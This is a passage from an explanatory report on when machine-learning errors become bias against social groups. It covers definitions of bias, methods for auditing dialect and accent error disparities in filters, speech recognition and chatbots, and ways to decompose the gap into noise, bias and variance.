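# When machine-learning error on language becomes prejudice against a social group

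## What "bias" means and when it becomes a moral complaint

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from examples. These models filter online comments, transcribe speech and answer questions, and all of them make errors. The standard word for a pattern in those errors is "bias". Statisticians use the word for a measurable property of an estimate, without implying blame, but in ordinary English it is an accusation, usually that someone treats one social group worse than another. The philosophers Danks and London argued in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) that this double use had muddled the debate about when an algorithm's bias calls for any response.

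Suppose a website's owners want software to remove abusive posts. In one week its users write 10,000 harmless posts, 9,000 of them in the majority's dialect and 1,000 in a minority's. Two filters catch the same abusive posts, and each wrongly removes 600 harmless ones.

| | Majority dialect (9,000 posts) | Minority dialect (1,000 posts) | All harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even filter | 540 removed (6%) | 60 removed (6%) | 600 removed (6%) |
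| Uneven filter | 450 removed (5%) | 150 removed (15%) | 600 removed (6%) |

A buyer who compares only overall performance will find no difference between the filters, because both have a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a classifier wrongly flags) of 6%. Anyone whose harmless post is removed has some grievance under either filter, and most of these people write in the majority dialect, even under the uneven filter. But only the uneven filter gives minority-dialect writers a complaint as a group. Their harmless posts are three times as likely to be removed, and they write a tenth of all harmless posts but a quarter of those wrongly removed. This gap between the groups' error rates is called an error disparity. The complaint may not succeed, since the minority group's 15% false positive rate can have several causes and some of them may excuse the filter's makers.

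### Statistical, inductive and social bias

Statistical bias is the systematic part of a model's error. For the simplest case, a single number that someone estimates from data, University of Pennsylvania course notes give the formula

bias = E[θ̂(X)] − θ

where θ is the true value, X is the data set, θ̂(X) is the estimate computed from it, and E is the average over all the data sets that chance might have supplied. An estimator can miss every single time and still have zero bias, provided its misses cancel out. (The scatter that remains is variance, a separate component of error.) The bias also need not be one fixed number. As the online lesson *Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out, it is a function of the true value, which is exactly what nobody knows.

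Statistical bias can differ between social groups even when no stereotype enters the calculation. Suppose a moderator wants to estimate what share of the posts in each dialect is abusive. She draws n posts, counts k abusive ones, and computes (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if she had seen one extra abusive post and one extra non-abusive post. This is a common precaution against concluding from a tiny sample that abuse never happens. If the true share is θ, her estimate averages (nθ + 1)/(n + 2), so its bias is (1 − 2θ)/(n + 2). Suppose the true share is 10% in both dialects. With 998 posts from the majority dialect, her estimate averages 10.08%. With eight posts from the minority dialect, it averages 18%. The rule pulls estimates towards one half, and the pull is stronger when the sample is smaller.

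Statisticians knowingly use biased estimators. Danks and London observe that these are often more reliable on small samples because they vary less from one sample to the next. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, sensibly add that the bias is worth having only as a means, and that a model with the same variance and less bias would generally be better.

Inductive bias is something else again, and no learner can do without it. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it, in a passage that Waters and Honenberger quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. (Gordon and DesJardins later widened the term to cover any factor that influences the choice, consistency included.)

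To see why a learner needs such a basis, suppose each post has three yes-or-no features: whether it contains an insult, whether it addresses someone as "you", and whether it is in capitals. That makes eight possible kinds of post, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds to remove. If the training examples give the right answer for five kinds, three remain unseen, and 2³ = 8 rules fit the examples perfectly. For any unseen kind, four of these rules remove it and four keep it. With more examples, fewer rules fit, but those that do always split evenly on any kind still unseen. A learner that uses only fit with the examples to choose a rule therefore cannot predict whether a new kind of post should be removed.

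A learner needs some basis for choosing among the eight surviving rules. Mitchell's candidates included knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the training data came from, and a preference for simple rules. "Every model is biased" is therefore true in this sense, but it excuses very little, because a bias could still favor the rule that gets all three unseen kinds wrong. As Waters and Honenberger stress, the argument proves that a learner needs some inductive bias, but it doesn't justify the particular bias a given model has.

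In *Varieties of Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) proposes a general theory in which a bias is whatever leads from evidence that fits many conclusions to one of them. For example, people see flat shaded circles on a page as bumps and hollows because the human visual system treats light as coming from above. Johnson calls a bias social when it leads from someone's membership of a social group to a conclusion about their traits. In Johnson's example, three evaluators reject Mary, who has applied to study mathematics. The first has written books claiming that women are inferior at abstract thought. The second sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary somehow less suitable. The third is a program trained on the careers of past students, most of whom were men. The first relies on an explicit belief, the second on an unconscious association and the third on a calculation of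 similarity, but all three go from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable".

A filter may be biased against a social group even though it usually has no field for its users' group. Johnson gives the example of a fourth evaluator, who looks only at test scores. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson argues, this evaluator may also be biased against women, because the scores stand in for gender. Spelling and grammar could stand in for a social group in the same way.

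Johnson's theory is deliberately neutral, so calling something a social bias does not condemn it. This report uses a separate term, "ethically charged bias", for a bias that gives people a moral complaint because of whom it burdens or because of what it expresses about them. In a 2016 draft, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan similarly used "prejudice" for a harmful bias.

### Deviation from a standard, or a broken symmetry

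Danks and London proposed a general definition of bias as "deviation from a standard", which obliges anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. According to the American labour statistics they cite, women hold 7.8% of the jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% of those in speech and language pathology. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on what the right distribution would be, which employment statistics can't settle. A self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh may have no statistical bias when judged for use in Pittsburgh, but a serious one when judged for use across the United States.

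Standards can also conflict. Danks and London imagine developers who build a system for allocating healthcare and fear that accurate data would lead it to preserve an unjust status quo. They might deliberately train it on data that depict the distribution they want, making it statistically biased in order to avoid moral bias. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make the general point that statistical bias is not always a moral problem and that a prediction can be morally unacceptable without it.

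The definition works well for the two filters. Both deviate by 600 posts from the standard "remove no harmless post", but only the uneven filter deviates from the standard "expose every dialect to the same risk". However, the definition is too broad. Waters and Honenberger object that every crime deviates from a legal standard and every failed tryout from an athletic one, yet nobody calls the burglar or the slow runner biased. Fazelpour and Danks speak of *systematic* deviation, which excludes accidents but does not obviously exclude habitual burglary.

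Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) starts from a similar idea. Kelly thinks bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review), where the norm must be genuine and not a mere convention. Counterexamples are easy to find, and Kelly supplies some himself. A pupil who makes the same mistake in every long division departs systematically from a genuine standard without being biased, and so does Johnson's speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle".

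On Kelly's diagnosis, the pupil's errors lack asymmetry. Typical biases fail to treat like cases alike, whereas the pupil gets every sum wrong in the same way. Waters and Honenberger use this observation to define a bias in AI as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". The definition fits both the bent coin and the racist employer. It also separates the two filters, because the uneven filter breaks the symmetry between dialects.

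The words "contextually relevant" matter a good deal in the symmetry definition, because calling something "unbiased" is incomplete without saying which groups are being compared. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Bias* describes a basketball referee who penalises the attacking player whenever a defender steps into the attacker's path, although the rules put the defender at fault. He does this to both teams equally often. The reviewer considers him incompetent rather than biased, and says Kelly's main account wrongly counts him as biased. Under the symmetry definition, he is unbiased between the teams but biased between attackers and defenders. Similarly, the even filter treats two dialects alike, but the table does not rule out that it treats teenagers and pensioners very differently.

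The symmetry definition has two further drawbacks. First, it is broad. Waters and Honenberger accept that any asymmetry can count as a bias of some kind, so a hospital that gives scarce treatment to the patients at greatest risk is biased, even though everyone wants it to do this. Second, it fits uniform error awkwardly. A thermometer that reads two degrees high in every room has a statistical bias but treats all rooms alike, so the broken symmetry has to be between upward and downward errors.

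An unbiased system can still be morally objectionable. The same review repeats a football player's remark that the coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone on the team the same, like dogs. A filter that wrongly removed 60% of the harmless posts in each of two dialects would treat the dialects equally, but it would be intolerable to speakers of both.

Since asymmetry alone is no fault, Waters and Honenberger give three grounds on which a bias can be unacceptable: it makes the system inaccurate about something it is supposed to represent, it distributes resources or attention unfairly, or it breaks a valid rule of procedure, such as a law of probability. The grounds can overlap. A model of consumers based on data that misrepresent women is inaccurate about women, and if it therefore works better for men, it may also be unfair. Both filters are inaccurate, so both are open to criticism on the first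 ground, but only the uneven filter's figures point to unfairness between dialects. Waters and Honenberger offer the grounds as a guide to what evidence and arguments to look for, not as a test that settles whether a bias is unacceptable. They allow that even an unfair bias may be tolerable if every feasible alternative is worse.

Philosophers still disagree about whether "bias" has a legitimate blameless sense. Antony (2022) holds that the word basically means only a bent or tendency, and that nothing is wrong with a coin that has one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea of a non-pejorative sense. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, resists that suggestion, and argues against Johnson that many central cases of bias are not a matter of evidence that fits several conclusions. The dispute matters little to someone who has to judge a filter, because the formula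 for statistical bias is the same whatever the English word implies.

*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that, in a policy or advocacy setting, calling an algorithm biased means making moral demands on other people to repair the system, compensate its victims or limit its use. Anyone who does so should be ready to say which standard the system breaks and why its owners ought to accept that standard.

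### What "unintended" leaves open

In work on language filters, the phrase "unintended bias" comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a model that scores comments for toxicity. Early versions gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers assume that every model is designed to express a bias. Theirs is meant to score toxic comments higher than other comments. If it also scores comments differently depending on the gender of the people they mention, which it is not meant to do, they call that unintended bias.

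The researchers then narrow the idea in stages. In the broadest version, a model has unintended bias if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. For text, it has unintended bias if it performs better on comments about some groups than on comments about others. In the version they actually measure and try to repair, it has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms ("gay", "muslim", "white") than on comments containing others. None of these definitions mentions intention, so a filter deliberately set to penalize comments containing the word "gay" would also meet the last one. "Unintended" describes how the researchers believe the pattern arose, but they cannot determine this from their measurements.

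They define unfairness separately, as a potential negative impact on society, particularly where individuals are treated differently. In their example, a model scores every comment containing "gay" above some threshold, toxic or not, and the effect depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above the threshold, people find it harder to discuss subjects in which the word naturally comes up, which is unfair to them. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones immediately, comments with the word appear sooner, which is unfair to everyone else. If the site reviews comments in that order but publishes them in one batch, the bias may have no unfair impact on any author.

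That last case is persuasive about delay and deletion, but less persuasive if people can also complain about what a bias expresses. A user who discovered that the site's software rates "I am a gay man" as toxic might reasonably object even if the comment appeared promptly.

The word "unintended" tends to confuse whether anyone intended a bias with whether it wrongs anyone, and either can be true without the other. Engineers intend a toxicity model to favor civil comments, and that preference in itself wrongs nobody. Kishore describes an Uber driver who accepts bookings from everyone except Black women and cancels theirs on some pretext; he intends the pattern, and it wrongs them. (Johnson notes that biased engineers could write their biases into code. A site owner who ordered a filter to delete a dialect because he disliked its speakers would be doing what the driver does.) Suppose instead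 that a model sends comments containing "gay" to the front of a queue, though nobody intended it to. If the site publishes in batches, no author loses anything. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, the same bias wrongs the people it silences. A bias can therefore be both unintended and ethically charged, and a developer who truthfully says "we never meant this" has not shown that the bias wrongs nobody.

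Whether a bias is intended can depend on how it is described. The moderator who added two imaginary posts to her sample deliberately chose a statistically biased rule, but she did not choose to overestimate abuse in the minority dialect. A company that measures the uneven filter's 15% and installs it anyway does not aim at the disparity either, but it knows the disparity exists.

### Language by a group and language about a group

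Dixon and colleagues' working definition would not catch the uneven filter, which makes errors on the language a group produces, whatever the topic. Their model's errors depend on what a comment is about, because certain words for groups raise the comment's score whoever writes them. A filter could treat every identity term identically and still remove 15% of the harmless posts about football and the weather written in one dialect.

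The standard example of the second problem comes from *Ethical by Design* (Leidner and Plachouras, 2017). It describes a hypothetical spoken dialogue system that is easy to use for a young man who works in finance and has a London pronunciation, but that may barely work for an elderly woman from Uddingston, near Glasgow. The system can fail her because of her pronunciation alone, even if she says nothing about Scotland, women or old age. The example is a thought experiment without measurements, and it varies age, sex, occupation and accent together, so it could not show which of them was responsible. It does show how a technical failure turns into a social one. Leidner and Plachouras expect automated systems to replace staffed information desks to save money, and a person whom the machine cannot understand may then have no other way to get an answer.

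The two kinds of error burden different people. When a filter penalises the word "gay", it removes comments by gay users, but also by a straight parent asking how to support a gay son. Penalising a dialect affects the people who write in it, including those who never mention their background. Both errors can affect the same post, as when someone writes in a minority dialect about belonging to that minority.

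Errors about a group and errors on a group's own language also call for different evidence. To test for errors about groups, a researcher can write a sentence, swap one identity term for another and compare the scores. This doesn't require knowing who the site's users are, and Dixon and colleagues chose to work with identity terms partly because that information is so often missing. To test for errors on a group's own language, someone has to establish which posts are in which dialect, and which are really harmless, before comparing error rates such as 5% and 15%.

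## Measuring whether errors fall on one group's language

To audit a system for error disparity, the auditor chooses the groups to compare, obtains samples of each group's language, decides which kind of error matters, computes the rate of that error for each group, and estimates how much of the difference could be due to chance. Obtaining the samples is usually the hardest step. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell observed in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) that texts often carry no record of the writer's social group, and that there are privacy reasons not to guess it.

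### Choosing the group and finding its language

The group can be the speakers of a dialect or the members of a race, and the two overlap only partly. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, though some speak it only lightly and others not at all. Its speakers may leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", where Standard American English (SAE), the variety that schools and publishers treat as the norm, would allow a contraction. They do not leave out "was". They also often shorten "test" to "tes'", but Mojarad and Tang (2026) point out in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that speakers of other varieties do too.

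Treating race and dialect as the same thing can distort the result. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran transcription software on interviews with Black speakers from three places. A linguist counted the AAE features in 150 of the recordings and found an average of 0.19 per word in Princeville, North Carolina, 0.088 in Washington, DC, and 0.047 in Rochester, New York. The software's median error rates followed the same order, at 38%, 31% and 20%. Rochester's rate was close to those for white speakers at two Californian sites, 18% and 15%, though its sample of 13 people is too small to characterize the city. A single average for "Black speakers" understates the errors that heavy users of AAE face and overstates them for people who use little of it.

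The most direct way to find a group's language is to ask people who they are. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 112 Washington State residents who had identified themselves as members of an ethnic community and consented to take part. Self-identification probably gives the fewest wrong labels, but it is slow and can leave tiny samples. That collection has 68 white speakers and five African American ones. Self-identification also tells the auditor each speaker's ethnicity but not their dialect, so someone still has to listen for how much of the dialect each person uses. The speakers have agreed to give up some privacy, but the auditor has to protect a file that links their voices to their ethnicity.

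Inferring dialect from location gives far more material. In 2016 Blodgett, Green and O'Connor combined the places people tweeted from with census figures on the racial make-up of those places, and used the result to identify tweets likely to be in AAE. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, describe the resulting corpus as 1.1 million tweets, mostly from 2013. (*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* did something similar for speech in 2023, with a classifier that picks out AAE from the audio.)

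Inferred labels can make the gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose that a fifth of the posts labelled as minority dialect actually belong to the majority. The uneven filter's measured false positive rate for the minority would then be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13% instead of 15%, and its gap with the majority would appear to be 8 points rather than 10. But a method that keeps only posts dense with dialect words may exaggerate the gap for the group as a whole, because it leaves out people who use the dialect lightly. Inferring labels also intrudes more on privacy, since none of the people who wrote the tweets agreed to have their race or dialect estimated.

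A third approach is to start from SAE texts and pay speakers of the dialect to rewrite them. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions for chatbots. This exposes no member of the public. The researchers also did not require the rewriters to disclose personal details, so they acknowledge that they can say little about how each rewriter's background shaped the wording. The risks are that a rewrite changes the question or that a rewriter exaggerates the dialect.

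Finally, a program can apply rules, such as "delete *is* before an adjective", to any SAE text. Rules cost almost nothing and involve no personal data, but they miss much of the dialect. One of Lin and colleagues' rewriters turned "encode the answer" into "wrap it up", a change no grammar rule would make. When the researchers applied such rules to the same questions, the models' performance fell less than it did on the human rewrites, even at the highest density of dialect features. A filter that passes a test on rule-generated dialect may therefore still work poorly on what real speakers write.

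Asking a language model to write the dialect is no safer. Dunlap and McCoy found that three models usually underused AAE's grammatical features or put them in the wrong places. The models also filled their invented interviews with poverty, gangs and absent fathers, so an auditor who used these texts would be testing how a filter responds to those topics as well as to the dialect.

### Choosing the error and computing it by group

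A filter has both a false positive rate and a false negative rate, which is the share of abusive posts it leaves up. False positives silence writers, while false negatives expose readers to abuse. If a site raises the score a post needs before removal, it will usually get fewer false positives and more false negatives, so an auditor who reports only one of the rates can make almost any filter look good.

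Wrongful removals should be measured as a share of each group's harmless posts, not of all its posts. If a filter removes 12% of one group's posts and 8% of another's, the gap doesn't by itself show a disparity in errors, because the groups may differ in their base rates (the share of their posts that really is abusive). However, the judgments about which posts are harmless can themselves be unfair to a dialect.

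Transcription needs another measure, since a transcript is rarely just right or wrong. The standard one is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person actually said. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, give an example from a speaker with an Indian accent, who said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys". OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Four words are wrong and two are extra, so the rate is 6/7, or 86%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. It also weighs all words equally, so that a lost "not" counts the same as a lost "the".

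The auditor must then decide what to compare the group with. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) notes that the comparison can be with everyone in the test or with a group thought to be privileged. The uneven filter's 15% is 9 points above its rate for all harmless posts and 10 points above its rate for the majority dialect. These two gaps are similar because the minority writes only a tenth of the posts. If it wrote half of them, its errors would raise the overall average so much that a comparison with that average would show only half the gap between the dialects.

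### Why a single cut-off can hide a gap

Most filters give each post a score, and the site's owners choose the cut-off for removal. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, argue that error rates at one cut-off can give a misleading picture of such a model. An example with twelve invented posts shows why.

| Posts | Scores |
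|---|---|
| Harmless, majority dialect | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Harmless, minority dialect | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 |
| Abusive, majority dialect | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

With a cut-off of 0.70, the site removes no harmless posts in either dialect, so an auditor would report no gap in false positives. If the owners lower the cut-off to 0.50 to catch more abuse, they remove half of the minority's harmless posts and none of the majority's. This gap appears without any change to the model, because the model already gave the minority's harmless posts higher scores.

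Borkan and colleagues propose measures that need no cut-off. Three of them use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and random guessing would give 0.5. The *subgroup AUC* compares abusive and harmless posts within the group. The *BPSN AUC* (for "background positive, subgroup negative") compares the group's harmless posts with everyone else's abusive ones, and a low value suggests false positives. The *BNSP AUC* compares the group's abusive posts with everyone else's harmless ones, and a low value suggests false negatives. The table contains 16 pairs of a harmless minority post and an abusive majority post. The harmless post scores higher in only one of them (0.65 against 0.60), so the BPSN AUC is 15/16, or 0.94.

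That looks healthy, which is why the researchers add the *average equality gap*. For harmless posts it is

½ − P(a random harmless post from outside the group outscores one from inside it)

and it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the ideal. In the table, a majority post outscores a minority post in one pair of 16, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, close to the maximum.

The researchers applied these measures to two versions of Jigsaw's toxicity model. They grouped comments by the identities mentioned rather than by who wrote them, but the same formulas work for dialects. On artificial test sentences containing "gay", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.57. It separated toxic sentences containing the word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it ranked a harmless sentence containing the word below a toxic sentence without it only 57% of the time, when chance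 would give 50%. A later version, trained with extra data, had a BPSN AUC of 0.84. The average equality gap for harmless sentences fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, which means that a harmless sentence containing "gay" was still scored as more toxic than about 97% of other harmless sentences, on average.

These measures have limits too. None of them detects that a model's scores are more spread out for one group if the average is the same and the scores of abusive and harmless posts still do not overlap. They also describe the model's scores, while people are affected by the decisions it makes at a particular cut-off. Someone judging a filter already in use therefore also needs the two error rates at the cut-off its owners have chosen, and probably at the cut-offs they might move to next.

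### How much of the gap could be chance

Another week's posts would give slightly different rates. For two independent samples, the usual approximation to the standard error of the gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of posts behind them. For the uneven filter this is √(0.15 × 0.85/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/9,000), or about 1.15 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The gap is therefore 10 points, with an interval from about 7.7 to 12.3. Chance alone is a very poor explanation of a gap like that.

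If the auditor could find only 100 harmless posts in the minority dialect and the filter removed 15 of them, the gap would still be 10 points, but the interval would widen to about 3 to 17. The filter might be slightly or severely uneven. Collecting more majority posts would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. The simple formula is also less reliable with small samples or rates near zero. Dunlap and McCoy, who compared rare grammatical features, used Newcombe's method, which builds on a more careful interval for each rate. Here it gives roughly 4 to 18 points.

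Both calculations assume that the posts are independent, but posts by the same person are not. If the original 1,000 minority posts came from 100 people who wrote ten each, and the filter treated all of a person's posts the same way, the sample would contain no more information than 100 posts by different people. The correct interval would then again be about 3 to 17. This problem is easy to overlook in speech research, where a few dozen people may supply thousands of recordings.

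Researchers often use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for a word error rate. They draw a new sample at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recompute the rate. They do this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Ginjala and colleagues used 200 draws. When each speaker contributes several recordings, it is better to redraw speakers than recordings. Neither kind of interval accounts for posts that someone assigned to the wrong dialect or wrongly judged harmless.

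### Natural speech and identical scripts

An auditor can compare natural samples of what each group says or writes, or matched pairs that have the same content and differ only in language variety or voice. Natural samples are closer to what people experience, but they mix differences in dialect with differences in topic, region and microphone quality. Matched pairs remove many of these other differences, but their reliability depends on how well they are matched.

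Koenecke and colleagues first tested natural speech. They selected 2,141 snippets per group, averaging 17 seconds, from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, so that the two sets were similar in age, gender and length. They ran the snippets through commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and compared the output with human transcripts. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which could be considered useless, made up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers.

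The gap in error rates may not be due only to how the speakers talked. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. To rule out differences in wording, the researchers compared error rates on 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Error rates on these phrases were lower, but most systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers (13% against 7% for Microsoft's). This is good evidence that word choice does not explain the gap. It does not fully separate pronunciation from region or recording quality, because recordings of the same words can still differ in both.

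Scott and colleagues held region constant by using only speakers from Washington State, who all read the same list of words inside the sentence "write ___ today". Across four commercial systems, the average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Chicano speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The design is clean, but the evidence is limited. There were only four speakers per group, so one unusual voice could shift an average noticeably, and IBM's system had the same 21% error rate for African American and white speakers. The paper appeared in 2025, but the tests date from 2022.

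Ginjala and colleagues conducted the more informative recent audit, testing nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. All nine had a higher word error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 2.79% of white speakers' words. Its error rate for Black speakers was the lowest in the study, but its relative gap between Black and white speakers, about three to one, was the largest. An older model, Wav2Vec2, had a much smaller relative gap between its best- and worst-served groups, but it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong, so the smaller gap is no reason to prefer it. The researchers sensibly recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the ratio.

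The study's figures for Whisper-large-v3 also show why a ratio needs a named comparison group. The error rates were 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for white speakers. If the two samples are treated as independent, an interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, so there is no clear gap between these two groups. Yet the study's summary measure, the highest group rate divided by the lowest, is 3.13 for this model, because another group's rate was only about 3.3%.

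Audits of natural speech have also found large gaps. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied patients talking to nurses in home healthcare. According to a later review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, one Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Both rates are far higher than those in the scripted tests, which suggests that tests using read prompts understate the errors patients would encounter.

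*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined whether newer systems have closed such gaps, testing 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The speakers had accents from the British Isles or spoke English as a second language; the study did not cover AAE. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points and shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents tends to inflate the gap, but does not explain why it would persist from year to year.

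The problem extends beyond transcripts. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes a test of two commercial systems that listen to a question and answer aloud. Given the same texts in different voices, the systems answered 93.8% and 94.6% of questions correctly for General American voices, and 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones. Both systems therefore gave nearly twice as many wrong answers to the Mandarin-accented voices.

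An overall word error rate can still hide what goes wrong within a dialect. Mojarad and Tang ran five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 AAE speakers and examined two features separately. When a speaker left out "is" or "are", the error rate for the whole utterance rose. When a speaker shortened a consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", the software tended to get that one word wrong and the overall rate hardly changed. That single error would matter a great deal to a patient if the word were the name of a medicine. Larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Because the study has no SAE speakers, it can show which features add to the disparity but not how large the disparity is.

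### The same question in two dialects

Auditors can match test items more closely in writing than in speech, because they can put the same question to a model in two dialects. Lin and colleagues took 1,216 questions with known answers from seven standard tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and had speakers of African American English (AAE) rewrite each one. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural. People who did not speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the original numbers and conditions, and a language model flagged suspect cases for human review. Rewrites that failed went back for correction.

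The researchers tested chatbots from five model families on both versions in late 2024. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the SAE questions and 52.9% of the AAE ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 81.0%, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, from 89.2% to 86.6%. Only the small Llama-3-8B had no statistically significant drop. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe that generation rather than current products.

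Matched pairs call for a different significance test. A question that a model solves in both dialects, or in neither, contributes nothing to the difference between them. McNemar's test, which the researchers used, therefore counts only the questions solved in one dialect and failed in the other. If b questions fail only in AAE and c fail only in SAE, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For o1 the drop of 2.6 points amounts to a net loss of about 32 questions. If that came from 60 failures only in AAE and 28 only in SAE, the statistic would be 11.6, which is hard to put down to luck. If it came from 300 and 268, the statistic would be 1.8, and the model would look erratic rather than biased.

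An average over tasks can also mislead. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop came from the 240 planning questions, on which its success rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in AAE. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its success rate on those questions in AAE rose to 66.2%. Someone using GPT-4o in AAE for programming would have noticed little difference, but it would have failed more than two-thirds of the time at scheduling a set of tasks unless the user knew to add that instruction.

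Lin and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by models having trouble with any unusual wording. For three models, they added typing errors to the SAE questions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger models still did worse on AAE than on SAE with typing errors, so unfamiliar text does not fully explain the result for those two.

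## Finding why the errors fall there

The test with typing errors ruled out one explanation for one gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used a more general method in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They split each group's error into noise, statistical bias and variance, which are sources of error in any trained model, and compared the groups on each part.

### Splitting the gap into noise, bias and variance

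Suppose a model scores posts from 0 to 1 for abusiveness, and its error on a post is the squared difference between its score and the correct one, Y. Let y* be the best prediction anyone could make from the words alone. Let ŷ be the model's prediction after training on one sample of posts, and ȳ the average of its predictions over all the samples that chance might have supplied. A group's expected error is then

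E[(Y − y*)²] + E[(y* − ȳ)²] + E[(ȳ − ŷ)²] = noise + bias + variance

where E averages over the group's posts and over training samples. (The middle term is statistical bias squared, measured from the best possible prediction.) Because each group's error is a sum, so is the gap between two groups:

gap = (N₂ − N₁) + (B₂ − B₁) + (V₂ − V₁)

Noise comes from information missing from the model's input. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) gives the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses approval from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian. A filter given only those words can't distinguish the two meanings, however well it is designed. It needs another input, such as the preceding conversation.

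A large bias term means the model is too simple for the group's language. A filter that gives every word a fixed score cannot represent a word that is an insult in one dialect and harmless in another. The word's score will favor whichever dialect supplied more of the training posts. The remedy is a more flexible model. Variance is high when the training data contains so few of the group's posts that the model's scores depend on which ones happened to be in the sample, and the usual remedy is more data.

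Here is an invented case.

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Minority dialect | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Minority dialect, four times the data | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Variance accounts for 0.07 of the original gap of 0.10. If variance falls in proportion to sample size, quadrupling the number of minority posts will cut the minority's variance from 0.08 to 0.02 and the group's total error to 0.09. Quadrupling the data again would reduce the error by only another 0.015. Even unlimited data would leave the minority's error at 0.07, so closing the rest of the gap requires a better model or better inputs.

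A developer can find this out before paying for any new posts. Retraining on a random half of the minority posts would double the variance to 0.16 and raise the total to 0.23. The increase, 0.08, equals the variance at full size. Chen and colleagues use a more general version of this trick. They train on samples of many sizes and fit the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ

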